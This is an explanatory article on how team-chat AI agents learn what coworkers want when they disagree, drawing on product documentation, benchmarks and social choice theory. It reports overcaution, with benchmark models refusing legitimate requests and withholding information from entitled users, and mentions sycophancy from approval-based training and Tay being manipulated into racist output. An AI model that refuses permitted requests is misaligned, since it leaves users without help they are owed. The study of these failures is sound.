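# Inferring what a team wants from ambient workplace cues when coworkers disagree

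## How an assistant in a team's chat learns what people want

An embedded agent is an AI system that works inside a team's shared channels and tools and serves several people at once. A channel, in messaging software such as Slack, is an ongoing group conversation that all its members can read. In one day, an agent in a channel might get a request from an engineer, a correction from her manager and a complaint from somebody in legal, all about the same document. Several companies released such agents in 2026, and they sell them partly on the promise that the agent will learn how a team works without anyone having to explain it each time.

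An assistant can learn what a team wants from its chat most easily when the team agrees. When colleagues disagree, it learns from those who write, react or complain in the channel, and some people do this far more than others. Whose wishes it should then act on depends partly on values and partly on facts about what silence at work usually means, how software handles lopsided data, and how language models treat a group.

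A principal is a person whose wishes the agent is supposed to act on. A chatbot normally has one at a time. An agent embedded in a team's chat has several, and much of the dispute is over whether every member of the channel is a principal to the same degree. An ambient cue is a sign of approval or disapproval that nobody addressed to the agent as an instruction, such as an emoji reaction, a curt tone, or a silence after a proposal. Implicit feedback is behavior that a system treats as evidence of preference although nobody offered it as a rating. A thumbs-up under a colleague's message is an ambient cue, but it becomes implicit feedback only if a system counts it as evidence. Attribution is a record of which person a wish or statement came from.

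### Claude Tag

The best-documented embedded agent is Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for Slack on June 23, 2026. An administrator gives it access to chosen channels, tools and data, and any member of a channel can then assign it a task by typing "@Claude". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude in each channel that works with everyone there, so one person can pick up a task where another left off. At launch, Anthropic said that its internal version creates 65% of its product team's code.

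Anyone in the channel can redirect a task that is already running. Anthropic's documentation gives an invented example in which Jordan asks Claude what is still open before a product launch. Four minutes later Sam, who didn't start the task and doesn't mention Claude by name, replies in the same thread that it should also include some vendor quotes. Claude adds the quotes and posts the result without checking with Jordan. That is harmless with vendor quotes, but the same rule would apply if Sam had asked for something Jordan disliked. Anthropic presents this openness as a selling point. Cat Wu, who heads product for two of the company's other agents, said that everyone in the channel can see the work and steer it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*.

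The agent also reads many messages that aren't addressed to it. In its first version, a small classifier looked at each new message in isolation and decided whether Claude should act. Anthropic removed the classifier in August. According to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude now uses messages from across the channel, its memory and any standing instructions to decide whether to reply, start deeper work in a thread, pass the message to work already under way, or stay quiet. In Anthropic's example, one engineer has a theory about a bug and another has the evidence for it, but neither asks for help. Claude reads the two messages together and opens an investigation. By Anthropic's measure, the change made Claude roughly 30% better at judging when to speak up unprompted.

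"Reads the room" and "ambient", Anthropic's word for an optional setting, both refer to Claude volunteering updates and following up on threads that have gone quiet. Readers could mistake either term for a claim that Claude gauges people's tone or learns from their reactions. Anthropic also notes that Claude stops reading a channel's top-level messages once about 100 have arrived since it last posted there, and starts again when someone mentions it.

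An agent carries information from one task to the next mostly through shared memory, the notes it keeps for a channel or workspace and reads in later tasks for anyone there. (A workspace is a company's whole Slack, or one large division of it.) Anthropic keeps these notes by channel and states that channel memory "isn't organized by person". The notes include the channel's conventions, who owns which piece of work, and decisions people made there. Claude saves some notes because a member asks it to, and others unprompted while it works. Anthropic warns that Claude chooses what to keep and may not save a passing remark, so it advises people to ask Claude explicitly to remember anything they want kept.

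Any member can ask Claude to list the notes it has saved, or to change or forget one. A standing instruction from one person goes into channel memory and, according to Anthropic's getting-started guide, "applies to everyone's threads in the channel". So if one member asks for reports as tables, everyone gets tables until someone asks for something else.

From a public channel, Claude can save workspace notes, which it reads in every channel of that workspace, including private ones. In Anthropic's example, Claude picks up a convention in a data-engineering channel and can use it when someone asks a question in the analytics channel. The launch post described a narrower design, in which memories stayed within channels that administrators define. Under the current design, one team's habit can affect work for people who never saw the conversation it came from.

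Claude Tag can still tell who said what. Its notes may well name people, since they include "who owns what". Administrators can also view a log of who requested each task, and when Claude posts in another channel on somebody's behalf, a line under the message usually names that person. But the memory design has no built-in way to link a remembered preference to the person who holds it. How much this matters depends on how unevenly people talk, which a later section covers.

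Some people can have more control than others. Anthropic gives each channel a written instructions field that outranks memory. By default, anyone in the channel who also belongs to the company's Claude organization can edit it, but an administrator can reserve that right. An Owner, the top administrative role, can open and delete the memory files directly. A company can give its managers the last word, but it has to set this up. In a channel where nobody does, Claude relies on what members have told it and what it chose to write down.

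### Comparable products

Other makers have built agents for the same setting, and they document rather different things about them.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Space in late September 2026. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, describes it as a shared workspace where people and AI edit the same pages, with comments and files alongside. OpenAI also offers agents that a team can share and add to Slack channels. In *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, the company says these agents are useful partly because they have memory and because people can guide and correct them in conversation.

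Slack's own product, Slack Code, dates from August 2026. It gives coding agents from several companies, including Claude Code and Cognition's Devin, dedicated channels where a whole team can watch and steer the work. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a designer added a design file to the channel halfway through a task and the agent used it. This follows the same pattern as the Sam-and-Jordan example, with a different vendor. It concerns the task at hand, and the article doesn't mention a lasting memory of what the team likes.

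xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXSI, makes the most explicit claim to learn a team's preferences. On September 28, 2026, it launched Team Bots, shared versions of its Grok Bot assistant. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes a Bot that everyone on a team can use, that can join Slack channels, and that keeps separate context and memories for each user. Five weeks later, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026) added that a Bot picks up a team's "knowledge and preferences" from all the people who use it, and that its grasp of them improves over time.

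According to SpaceXSI's *Create and manage Bots*, a Team Bot can learn things for the whole team, but its owner or a Manager (a role with editing rights over the Bot) approves what it learns from teammates. What it remembers about working with a particular person isn't shared with anyone else. Anthropic's channel memory has no such approval step. Each design affects whose wishes count, whether or not either company thought of it that way. Without an approval step, the memory favors people who take the trouble to speak to the agent. Requiring approval favors whoever gives it, but also makes one identifiable person responsible for noticing that a "team preference" came from a single enthusiast.

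Slackbot, the assistant built into Slack, mostly avoids the problem of disagreement between coworkers by keeping a separate memory for each user. It builds each memory from that user's conversations and updates it weekly, and the user can edit or delete the entries. Typical entries record that someone's writing style is concise, or that the tone should be warm but professional. Slack claims only that Slackbot stores preferences about tone, not that it detects a person's mood from their tone. Disagreement can still arise when Slackbot has to produce something that several people will use.

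### Three routes from a cue to behavior

Suppose the agent proposes a meeting and a team member replies, "another call, great". That remark could change the agent's behavior through the current context, shared memory, or training. These routes differ in how long the effect lasts and who can find out about it.

The current context is the text a language model has in front of it as it produces its next output. If that text includes a thread with the remark "another call, great", the model's next proposal may contain fewer calls. The model itself doesn't change, so the remark stops having any influence once it is no longer part of the input. All the makers of shared agents above document some version of this, because people steer a task by writing to the agent or in a thread it reads. However, the makers only document that messages can steer the agent. None of them promises in these documents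 that the model will also recognize the sarcasm in a remark like this one, which depends on how well it interprets text.

An agent with shared memory turns the remark into a note, perhaps "avoid scheduling calls", and reads it back during later tasks, including tasks for people who weren't in the original conversation. Members can still find and change the note. But the note is the agent's paraphrase, and in writing it the agent has already decided whether one person's complaint reflects what the team wants and whether a complaint about one call applies to calls in general. Anthropic and SpaceXSI both document memory of this sort for saving facts, instructions, decisions and preferences, which leaves open how much an agent would save from cues such as a raised eyebrow or an emoji.

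To train the model itself on reactions, a developer would collect them from many conversations, convert each into a score for the output it followed, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) to make well-received kinds of output more likely. The change would reach every team that uses the model, and no team member could correct it by editing a file. Developers routinely train language models on people's ratings of answers, and researchers study what happens when the signal is users' approval, including whether it breeds sycophancy (a tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or of their considered interests). Training on the reactions that coworkers leave in a shared channel is a research topic, and none of the makers above documents it as a feature of its agent.

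The available documentation mostly suggests that this doesn't happen. The Claude app's entry in Slack's directory says in effect that Slack conversations aren't used to train Anthropic's models by default, although the wording refers to the older Claude app that Claude Tag replaced. Slack's *Privacy Principles* says that the company doesn't develop generative models from customers' data, but does analyze messages and usage to build smaller models that recommend emoji and channels. Those smaller models learn from workplace behavior, but they don't infer how a team wants its reports.

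Reactions reach Claude Tag in some form, since Anthropic counts a reaction that reaches Claude as activity when it works out whether a session has been idle long enough to delete. That is a data retention rule, so it is weak evidence that Claude infers what anyone wants from a thumbs-up. In *Message and collaborate*, SpaceXSI advises customers to use reactions for "lightweight acknowledgement", to write a reply when the Bot needs a changed instruction, and never to rely on a reaction alone for a safety-critical decision.

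In current products, ambient cues are mainly a problem of context and memory. This is still a serious concern, because a single note can determine how the assistant behaves in a channel for months.

### What people want, what they show, what the agent records

"The team's preferences" can mean what each person wants, what they show through messages, reactions and silences, or what the agent records. The agent's record may be a fair summary of what people showed, a poor one, or missing entirely. Information can be lost between wanting and showing or between showing and recording, and the remedies differ. More careful note-taking can fix the second kind of loss, but it can't recover a wish that someone never revealed.

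An invented team illustrates the difference and appears again in later sections. Six people need a regular way to keep each other informed, and their embedded agent will set it up. The options are a daily call (A), a daily written note (B) and a weekly call (C). The ratings, from 0 to 10, show how much each person really wants each option. The agent can see only the last column, not the ratings.

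| Person | Position | A: daily call | B: daily written note | C: weekly call | Cues the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Head of the team | 9 | 4 | 5 | 3 in favor of A |
| Deniz | Senior, talkative | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 in favor of A |
| Priya | Team member | 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 messages in favor of B |
| Tom | Team member | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 polite thumbs-up for A |
| Lena | Team member | 3 | 9 | 6 | None |
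| Omar | Team member | 4 | 8 | 5 | None |

Tom likes the daily call least, but the only sign he gives is a thumbs-up for it, perhaps out of politeness to Mara, who proposed it. Lena and Omar have clear preferences but don't show them. Mara wants the daily call slightly more than Deniz does, but Deniz shows far more support for it because Deniz is more active in general.

Suppose the agent saves the note "The team prefers a daily call." This is an understandable reading of the last column, but it omits Priya's two messages, which the agent could have read, and doesn't show that anyone disagreed or that most of the enthusiasm came from one person. Under Claude Tag's rules, Priya could have the note changed, and Deniz could then have it changed back. A scrupulous agent might instead record every cue with a name and date, but its notes would still list Tom as a supporter of the daily call.

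There are four main views on what the agent should do for this team. The first is that it should follow those in charge, because the organization has already settled who decides and an assistant should not reopen the matter. The second is that it should combine everyone's wants, including those of people who say little, and pick the option that is best for the group as a whole. The third is that it should ignore private tastes and learn the team's conventions, which are the ways of doing things that the group expects of everyone and enforces whether or not each member likes them. The fourth is that it should ask the team, because a direct question reveals what people want more reliably than any amount of watching them.

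## The view that the agent should follow those in charge

A company usually settles who decides what long before it installs an embedded agent. A decision right is the authority to settle a certain kind of question, such as which supplier to use or how often a team meets. Mara has that right over meetings in the invented team because she heads it. If the team misses a deadline because nobody knew what the others were doing, her own manager will ask her about it. On the first view, the agent should accept this arrangement and set up the daily call Mara proposed.

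Much of the case for this view rests on accountability. Suppose the agent worked out, correctly, that most of the team would rather have a daily written note, and set that up instead. It would have overridden Mara, the one person the company holds responsible, based on an estimate she may never have seen. If the notes failed, she would take the blame for a choice she hadn't made. People who dislike Mara's decisions can argue with her or go to her manager, but it's much less clear whom they would argue with about an agent's guess at what they all want.

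Mara may also know things that the others don't. The team's ratings only measure how much each person wants an option. If a serious problem once sat unread in a written update for two days, she might insist on a call even though few people enjoy it.

A stated rule is also easier to audit. Anyone can compare "follow Mara on meetings" with what the agent did, but "do what the team would want" is much harder to check because nobody has written down the right answer. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants from its models, says that clear rules make violations easier to identify and a model harder to manipulate. It still favors good judgment in most cases, and says rules make most sense where errors are severe, judgment is unreliable or people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Choosing wrongly between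 a call and a note is hardly a severe error, but the worry about exploitation does apply to a shared channel. An agent that counts reactions gives more influence to anyone who reacts more, and Deniz already supplies 9 of the team's 15 cues. Under a rule that names Mara, more reactions from Deniz would not change what the agent does.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies rank the people who instruct their models, but mainly by their relationship to the product rather than their position at work.

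Askell and colleagues describe three types of principal: Anthropic, operators (the companies or individuals who build a service on Claude), and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, because of their roles and how much responsibility and accountability they have. It should treat an operator somewhat like a manager, and follow reasonable instructions even when given no reason. But the order is "not a strict hierarchy". Operators can't override certain things that users are entitled to, and an operator who asks for something clearly harmful loses some of Claude's trust.

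This order doesn't put Mara above Priya, because both are users when they write to the agent. The operator can change that. It can give users more latitude, up to the operator's own level of trust, or stop them from changing some behavior, such as the language Claude replies in. It can also tell Claude to believe what users say about their occupation. The current version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* covers multiple users more directly. An operator can tell Claude how to prioritize them, and a user can have authority in one area of work but not in another, such as when one person is in charge of a project's design and another of its resources.

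OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, has a system of ranks called the chain of command. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, which the model uses to resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 29, 2026 revision with the previous version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. As with Anthropic's order, these three ranks alone don't establish whether Mara or Priya has more authority, so a developer would presumably have to add an instruction that does.

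The October revision adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI also asks for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, so it doesn't want its models to wait for an order about everything.

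It does set a limit that supporters of the authority view will like. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what that person might eventually decide as a decision already made. OpenAI wrote this about individual users, developers and itself, but extending it to a team seems reasonable. The agent may predict that six people would settle on a written note after a good discussion, but they haven't had that discussion yet. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't assume that Mara's thumbs-up under a message is a ruling.

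### A formula for several principals

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. They note that developers train language models mostly on conversations with one user. When several people write to such a model, the software usually puts all their messages into a single "user" slot with a name in front of each. The model then has to work out from the text that the messages come from different people who want different things.

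In their formula, the agent chooses the action *a* that achieves

**max Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F(Cₛ, Π)**

where Σᵢ means adding up over all *N* users.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | An action the agent could take, such as a reply, a use of a tool or a decision to disclose something |
| i | One of the users, numbered from 1 to N |
| wᵢ | The priority weight of user i, which is zero or more |
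| Uᵢ | The utility of user i: a number for how well the action serves that person, including task success, privacy and preferences |
| Cᵢ | The private context of user i, such as personal background or a calendar |
| pᵢ | The authority level of user i |
| Cₛ | The shared context, which the agent can see |
| Π | The explicit policy that the agent has to follow |
| F | The set of actions that the policy permits in that context |

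The policy contains two kinds of hard limit. A precedence rule forbids the agent from satisfying a lower-ranking person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone higher up. An access rule allows it to reveal private information only to people the policy authorizes. The agent first discards every action that breaks one of these rules. From the remaining actions, it picks the one with the highest sum of people's utilities, each multiplied by that person's weight.

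The weights come from outside the formula, and a lot depends on them. Take the ratings in the invented team as utilities, give Mara a weight of *w* and give everyone else a weight of 1. The daily call then scores 9w + 20 and the written note scores 4w + 38, so the call wins once Mara's weight passes 3.6. Nothing in the mathematics explains why she should have a weight of 4 rather than 3. (Giving everyone the same weight is one version of the second view, which the next section takes up.)

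Precedence avoids this difficulty only if Mara has made a request. If she has asked for a call and Priya has asked for a note instead, precedence rules out the note, whatever Mara's weight. If Mara has never said how long the updates should be, precedence rules out nothing, and the agent is left with the weighted sum. That sum requires everyone's utilities, which the agent can't see in the invented team.

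### Muses-Bench

Yang and colleagues also built a benchmark, Muses-Bench, and ran 26 models on it. Its three scenarios each fix the weights and rules in advance.

In the first, people of different rank give the agent instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive might want to stop developing new models and have the agent draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer wants to continue and post progress updates on a personal blog. Each simulated person has an authority level, from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for an executive. When instructions conflict, the agent has to prioritize those from higher-ranking people. It also has to respect an overall objective, such as the company's security.

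This scenario produces two scores. The first, F1, compares the instructions the model accepts with those it should accept under the rules. It is twice the number of instructions on both lists, divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a model should accept four instructions and accepts five, three of them correctly, it gets 6/9, or about 0.67. It loses points both for obeying the wrong people and for refusing requests it could have met. The second score, execution accuracy, comes from a separate set of tasks with simple requirements that software can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words. It is the share of those requirements that the model's output meets. When users conflict, only the highest-ranking user's requirements count. A badly formatted or empty reply scores zero.

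In the second scenario, the agent guards something confidential, such as a salary database. It has a list of authorized people, and others try to get access through false claims, pressure or role-play. In the third, the agent must find a meeting time that suits every required attendee. Some simulated attendees give their availability at the start, and others reveal part of it only when the agent asks.

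GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, has the best average in the latest version, 90.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 with 87.0 and Gemini 3 Pro with 85.6. Scheduling was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 found a valid time in only 80.1% of cases. Some models protected secrets largely by refusing too much. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for keeping information from people without access, but only 60.4 for giving it to people entitled to it.

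Nearly every model had lower execution accuracy when users' instructions conflicted than when they were consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 on a 100-point scale. The strongest newer models started higher and fell less. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 94.2 to 86.8, and GLM-5.3 from 94.2 to 91.2.

Yang and colleagues attribute these drops to conflict, but their own control tests make that less certain. They tested four somewhat older models on the top-ranking users' requests from the conflict cases, with nobody else present. If disagreement caused the errors, accuracy should have recovered. It did for Qwen3-30B, which rose from 60.2 to 71.2, and GPT-4o-mini improved from 49.7 to 55.5. But GPT-5.2 barely changed, from 77.3 to 77.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.6 to 66.5. For those two, the tasks in the conflict cases were probably harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol weren't among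 the four models, so it's hard to know how much of their drop comes from people disagreeing.

Spelling out the rule in more detail didn't reliably help either. The researchers gave the same four models a register of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8, and the other two showed no clear change. So a model may break a rule even when the rule is clear to an auditor. This doesn't refute the argument from auditing. The researchers could count 121 non-compliant outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 368 conflict cases because they had a rule to check them against. Producing such a number for "do what the team would want" would require first settling what the team wants.

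In another control, a single organizer spoke for all the attendees of a meeting, and success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for every model tested. With attendees' full availability given at the start, GPT-5.2's success rate went from 63.0% to 94.4%. Agents evidently find it easier to deal with one person than to keep track of several. But this result supports the authority view less than it appears to, because the organizer answered from everybody's calendar. Mara has no comparable record of what Tom, Lena and Omar want, so dealing only with her would make the agent's job easier without telling it anything about them.

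All of this concerns obedience to explicit rules. The users state their requests in words, and the first scenario gives the order of rank, so an agent never has to decide whether "another call, great" is a complaint or whether a thumbs-up from Tom means he agrees. The researchers say they test compliance with explicit policies and leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. A model with a perfect score could still be bad at inferring what a team wants from ambient cues.

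The researchers suggest that without a rule, a model facing a conflict may favor assertive wording or roles that come up often, because developers train models to serve one user at a time. That would benefit Deniz at Lena's expense. The suggestion is plausible, but they didn't measure whether this happens.

### Where rank gives no answer

The scores for newer models suggest that agents are getting better at obeying a stated order of rank. It is harder to determine how much of what a team does is covered by such an order.

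Suppose Tom, who maintains the team's database, calls a proposed change to it a mistake, but Mara, who hasn't worked on a database in years, gives the proposal a thumbs-up. An agent that weighs cues by seniority would side with Mara on a question that the company employs Tom to answer. Whether the agent's summaries should use bullet points is mostly a matter of taste, and Mara's taste shouldn't get extra weight just because she manages the five other readers.

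Most ambient cues probably concern questions like these. When Mara has decided something and told the agent, it has an instruction and doesn't need to study anyone's reactions. It needs cues for other matters, and rank helps least with those.

A defender can reply that Mara still decides whatever she hasn't delegated. That may describe the company correctly, but the agent then has to infer her wishes from her cues, which is the guesswork the view was supposed to avoid. She might have meant her thumbs-up as a decision, or as encouragement to whoever wrote the message. If she meant it as encouragement and the agent saves it as a standing rule, the team gets a policy that nobody chose, backed by her authority as head of the team. A sensible version of the view therefore has to distinguish Mara's decisions from her other reactions and treat only the decisions as binding.

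This view also has to specify whether the other five people are the agent's principals. On a strict reading, only Mara is. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in roughly that position, where an agent represents one person while another party presses it for secrets or concessions. Nine models failed in at most 19.5% of runs. Three failed in more than half, mainly because they refused legitimate requests. The agents were dealing with people like a buyer haggling over a used car, so the results don't carry over directly to a team. But the comparison shows the problem with the strict reading, which is that the agent would treat Priya rather like that buyer. A milder reading keeps all six people as principals and gives Mara's decisions priority when requests conflict. This is closer to how the formula handles precedence, and much easier to defend.

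Even an agent that follows the milder reading can make an existing imbalance worse. People often defer to senior colleagues already, as a later section describes, and an agent that also defers adds to the effect. Yang and colleagues warn that "encoding seniority alone risks reinforcing organizational power asymmetries". They describe the fixed hierarchy in Muses-Bench as a test setting, not a recommendation. They think that authority in a real workplace should come from an explicit policy about who owns a task, who has delegated what and who has consented, and that users should be able to contest the agent's decisions.

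Dividing authority by area is also the best reply to the objections about taste and expertise. Authority doesn't have to mean seniority. Tom could decide about the database and Mara about meetings, and the agent could leave matters of taste to whoever will use the result. Anthropic's provision for users with authority in different areas allows this. One of the control tests suggests that models can often follow such a division, too. The researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the model that authority followed ownership of the task. Accuracy hardly changed for three of the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it partly went by job titles despite the instruction.

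Someone still has to write down who owns what. A company will probably do this for budgets and databases, but probably not for the tone of a weekly summary. It can also be unclear where one person's authority ends. How the team keeps itself informed could be Mara's decision because she runs the team, or it could belong to the people who have to write and read the updates. The right to contest a decision mainly helps people who are willing to use it, so it does little for Lena and Omar if they stay silent.

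If meetings are Mara's decision, the agent sets up the daily call (A), which four of the six people rate at 4 or lower. A defender of this view can accept that, because Mara would have chosen the call without an agent, so the agent hasn't made anyone worse off, and the four can still try to persuade her. The agent could also help them without disobeying anyone, by setting up the call and telling Mara that Priya has twice asked for a written note, which might change her mind. But it couldn't tell her that Lena and Omar feel the same way, and from what it has seen, Tom favors the call.

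## The view that everyone's wants should be combined

If the agent sets up the daily call, Lena and Omar have to attend too, and the call takes as much of their time as it would if they had argued against it. On the second view, the agent should therefore take their wishes into account as well.

Combining everyone's wants is most attractive where rank doesn't settle the question, as with the tone of a weekly summary, because treating all six readers alike is the obvious starting point. It also keeps people from gaining influence by talking more, since Deniz's nine cues still express one person's wishes. The agent could do this without overruling Mara, either by combining wants only when she has left a choice open or by telling her which option would suit the team best and letting her decide.

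The agent first has to learn what each person wants. It then needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one choice. Both steps are hard, and some of the difficulties would remain even if everybody in the channel spoke up.

### Assistance games

Computer scientists often model the learning step as an assistance game, in which one person and one machine both act to maximize the person's payoff, but at first only the person knows what produces it. The machine treats the person's behavior as evidence and acts on its best estimate. If Priya shortens every summary the agent writes for her, the agent infers that she likes short summaries. Priya has a reason to make her edits clear, since she benefits when the agent learns correctly.

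*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended this to several people. Each person *i* has a private payoff function Rᵢ, and the machine tries to maximize W(R₁, …, R_N), where W is an aggregation rule such as the sum of the payoffs or the lowest of them. The machine's objective is now a good result for the group, while Priya (in the model, at least) wants a good result for herself, so she may gain by misleading the machine about her tastes.

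Combining people's wants is also hard when everyone is honest. If one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. But each person picks their own favorite, so a machine that watches them never sees anyone choose the middle option. To identify it as the best, the machine also needs to know how much each person values the options they don't pick. Fickinger and colleagues proved that with one person who reliably picks the best option, a machine can watch, copy the favorite and lose nothing. With several people, its losses can grow in proportion to the time it spends watching and acting.

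The weekly call in the invented team is an option of this kind. All six members find it tolerable, but nobody likes it best, so nobody would show the agent that they want it.

### Why people may have a reason to mislead the agent

The incentive to mislead is very general. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that strategic voting, in which people misstate their preferences to get a result they like better, can't be ruled out in any voting system that has no element of chance, can produce at least three different results, and lets no single person dictate which. At least one person's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do, so that person can't act on their true preferences and be sure of having done as well as possible.

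The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example using the Borda count. Fifteen people rank four options, and each option gets 4 points for every first place, 3 for every second place, and so on. Option z beats x by 52 points to 51. One person's true order is y, x, z, w. If they submit x, y, w, z instead, x wins by 52 to 51, an outcome they prefer.

Gibbard's proof covers not only ballots but any procedure in which people choose from a set of possible actions and the combination of actions determines the result. So it applies to an agent that watches emoji reactions and then picks a daily call, a written note or a weekly call.

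The theorem shows only that opportunities for manipulation exist, and people may not take them. To manipulate a large election, a voter would need to know a lot about how others plan to vote. Manipulation is easier in a team of six, because people know roughly what their colleagues want and adding a few extra thumbs-ups takes no calculation. But if Deniz doesn't know that the agent learns from reactions, his enthusiasm isn't strategic.

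A majority vote between two options is an exception, because it gives nobody a reason to lie. Another exception is a choice along a single scale, where each person likes an option less the further it is from their ideal. The length of a daily update is probably such a choice. Suppose the six people want 50, 100, 100, 150, 200 and 400 words, and the agent always takes the third-lowest figure, 100. The person who wants 400 gains nothing by asking for 2,000. Fickinger and colleagues set such special cases aside because preferences in real tasks tend to be more complicated, but many of the decisions a team's agent has to make are that simple.

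The agent could instead draw one of the six names at random and do what that person wants. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since a person's answer matters only if the agent draws their name. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a way to align AI that people can't manipulate. For the invented team, the rule would choose the written note with a probability of two-thirds, the daily call with a probability of one-third, and never the weekly call. The rule also needs everyone's true first choice, and the paper deliberately leaves aside how to estimate preferences.

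### When work reveals preferences

Another possible remedy is to watch behavior that matters to people for its own sake. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, analyzed games in which people first do some work, which reveals something about their preferences, and the machine then acts for the whole group. They call such a game collegial if people earn enough of the total reward through their own work.

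Person *i* chooses how to work so as to maximize

**β · Rᵢ(own work) + Rᵢ(what the machine then does)**

where β measures how much the person's own work matters to them compared with the machine's action. When the machine's action involves chance, the second term is its expected value. Suppose all payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to M.

To mislead the machine, a person has to work in a way they like less than their favorite way. Payoffs are whole numbers, so the person loses at least 1 point, which is multiplied by β. They can gain at most M points by influencing the machine. So if β is greater than M, people always lose more than they gain by misleading the machine, and everyone does best by working the way they prefer. This holds for any aggregation rule. It doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people care only about the final result.

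The requirement is demanding because, on the 0 to 10 scale used for the invented team, a person's own work would have to matter to them more than ten times as much as what the agent does afterwards. If payoffs don't have to be whole numbers, β has to exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. This threshold can be very large, since people who are almost indifferent between two ways of working lose very little by pretending.

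Even a smaller β reduces the incentive to lie. Fickinger and colleagues considered three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's payoffs adding up to 1. Suppose the other two voters have chosen different options, neither of them your favorite. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, which is worth one-third to you on average. If you switch to your second choice, it wins outright, so you gain by lying whenever that option is worth more than one-third to you. This is true for one-third of all possible sets of payoffs. When β is 1, you also receive the payoff of the option you vote for, so lying means giving something up, and the share falls to one-ninth.

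One of two people in a simulated grid tried to steer the machine, but began to behave honestly once β passed about 100. The two people's combined payoff then rose considerably. The researchers note that they studied fairly simple problems, and the figure of 100 is not an estimate for an office.

### Emoji reactions cost almost nothing

A thumbs-up takes a second and doesn't commit anyone to anything. Deniz can add five more without having to sit through five more calls. In the formula, β is close to zero for a reaction, so Gibbard's theorem applies fully.

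Fickinger and colleagues discuss a case that resembles a workplace channel. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter messages, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because offensive messages have worse consequences for the sender there. That seems right about racist messages. Slack shows who left each reaction, and few people would want their manager to see them sabotage the agent.

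But in the proof, a person who lies suffers because of the preferences that the machine is trying to learn. Someone who hates calls, for example, suffers by holding them. At work, the consequences of a reaction depend mostly on what colleagues think of it, which can make people less honest. Deniz can exaggerate his enthusiasm for calls without harming his reputation. An honest thumbs-down on Mara's proposal might hurt Tom more than the polite thumbs-up he gave it.

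The agent would do better to look at what people choose to do when it takes them time or effort. If Lena writes up her progress for colleagues every afternoon although nobody requires it, this is better evidence than any emoji that she values written notes. The collegial argument supports relying on such behavior, but only if Lena is free to choose how she works and the agent's later actions don't matter too much compared with her own work. A team with a compulsory daily call gives her little chance to show that she would rather write. In the first of the two papers, Fickinger and colleagues note that the weight on people's own behavior falls as the machine acts more often. An agent with shared memory may act on one note for months, which gives people more reason to influence that note and makes any single afternoon's work less reliable as evidence.

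Even then, behavior mainly reveals people's favorites. To learn more, the second paper describes a method in which the machine repeatedly lets each person choose an action but carries it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. People who would rather have good things sooner choose their favorite first, then their second favorite, and so on, giving the machine a full ranking. A team could try something similar by letting people sample each kind of update in the order they prefer, although few teams would put up with this for every small decision.

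### Adding up ratings or protecting the unhappiest person

Even if the agent had everyone's true ratings, it would still need a rule for combining them. Researchers on group recommender systems, which suggest things like films or trips to several people at once, have long used a few simple rules. *AgentGR* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists average satisfaction, most pleasure and least misery among the early ones. Average satisfaction gives the same winner as the additive rule, which picks the option with the highest sum of ratings. Most pleasure picks the option with the highest single rating, and least misery picks the option whose lowest rating is highest.

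For the invented team they give different answers:

| Rule | A: daily call | B: daily written note | C: weekly call | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (sum of ratings) | 29 | 42 | 31 | B |
| Least misery (lowest rating) | 2 | 3 | 5 | C |
| Most pleasure (highest rating) | 9 | 9 | 6 | A or B |
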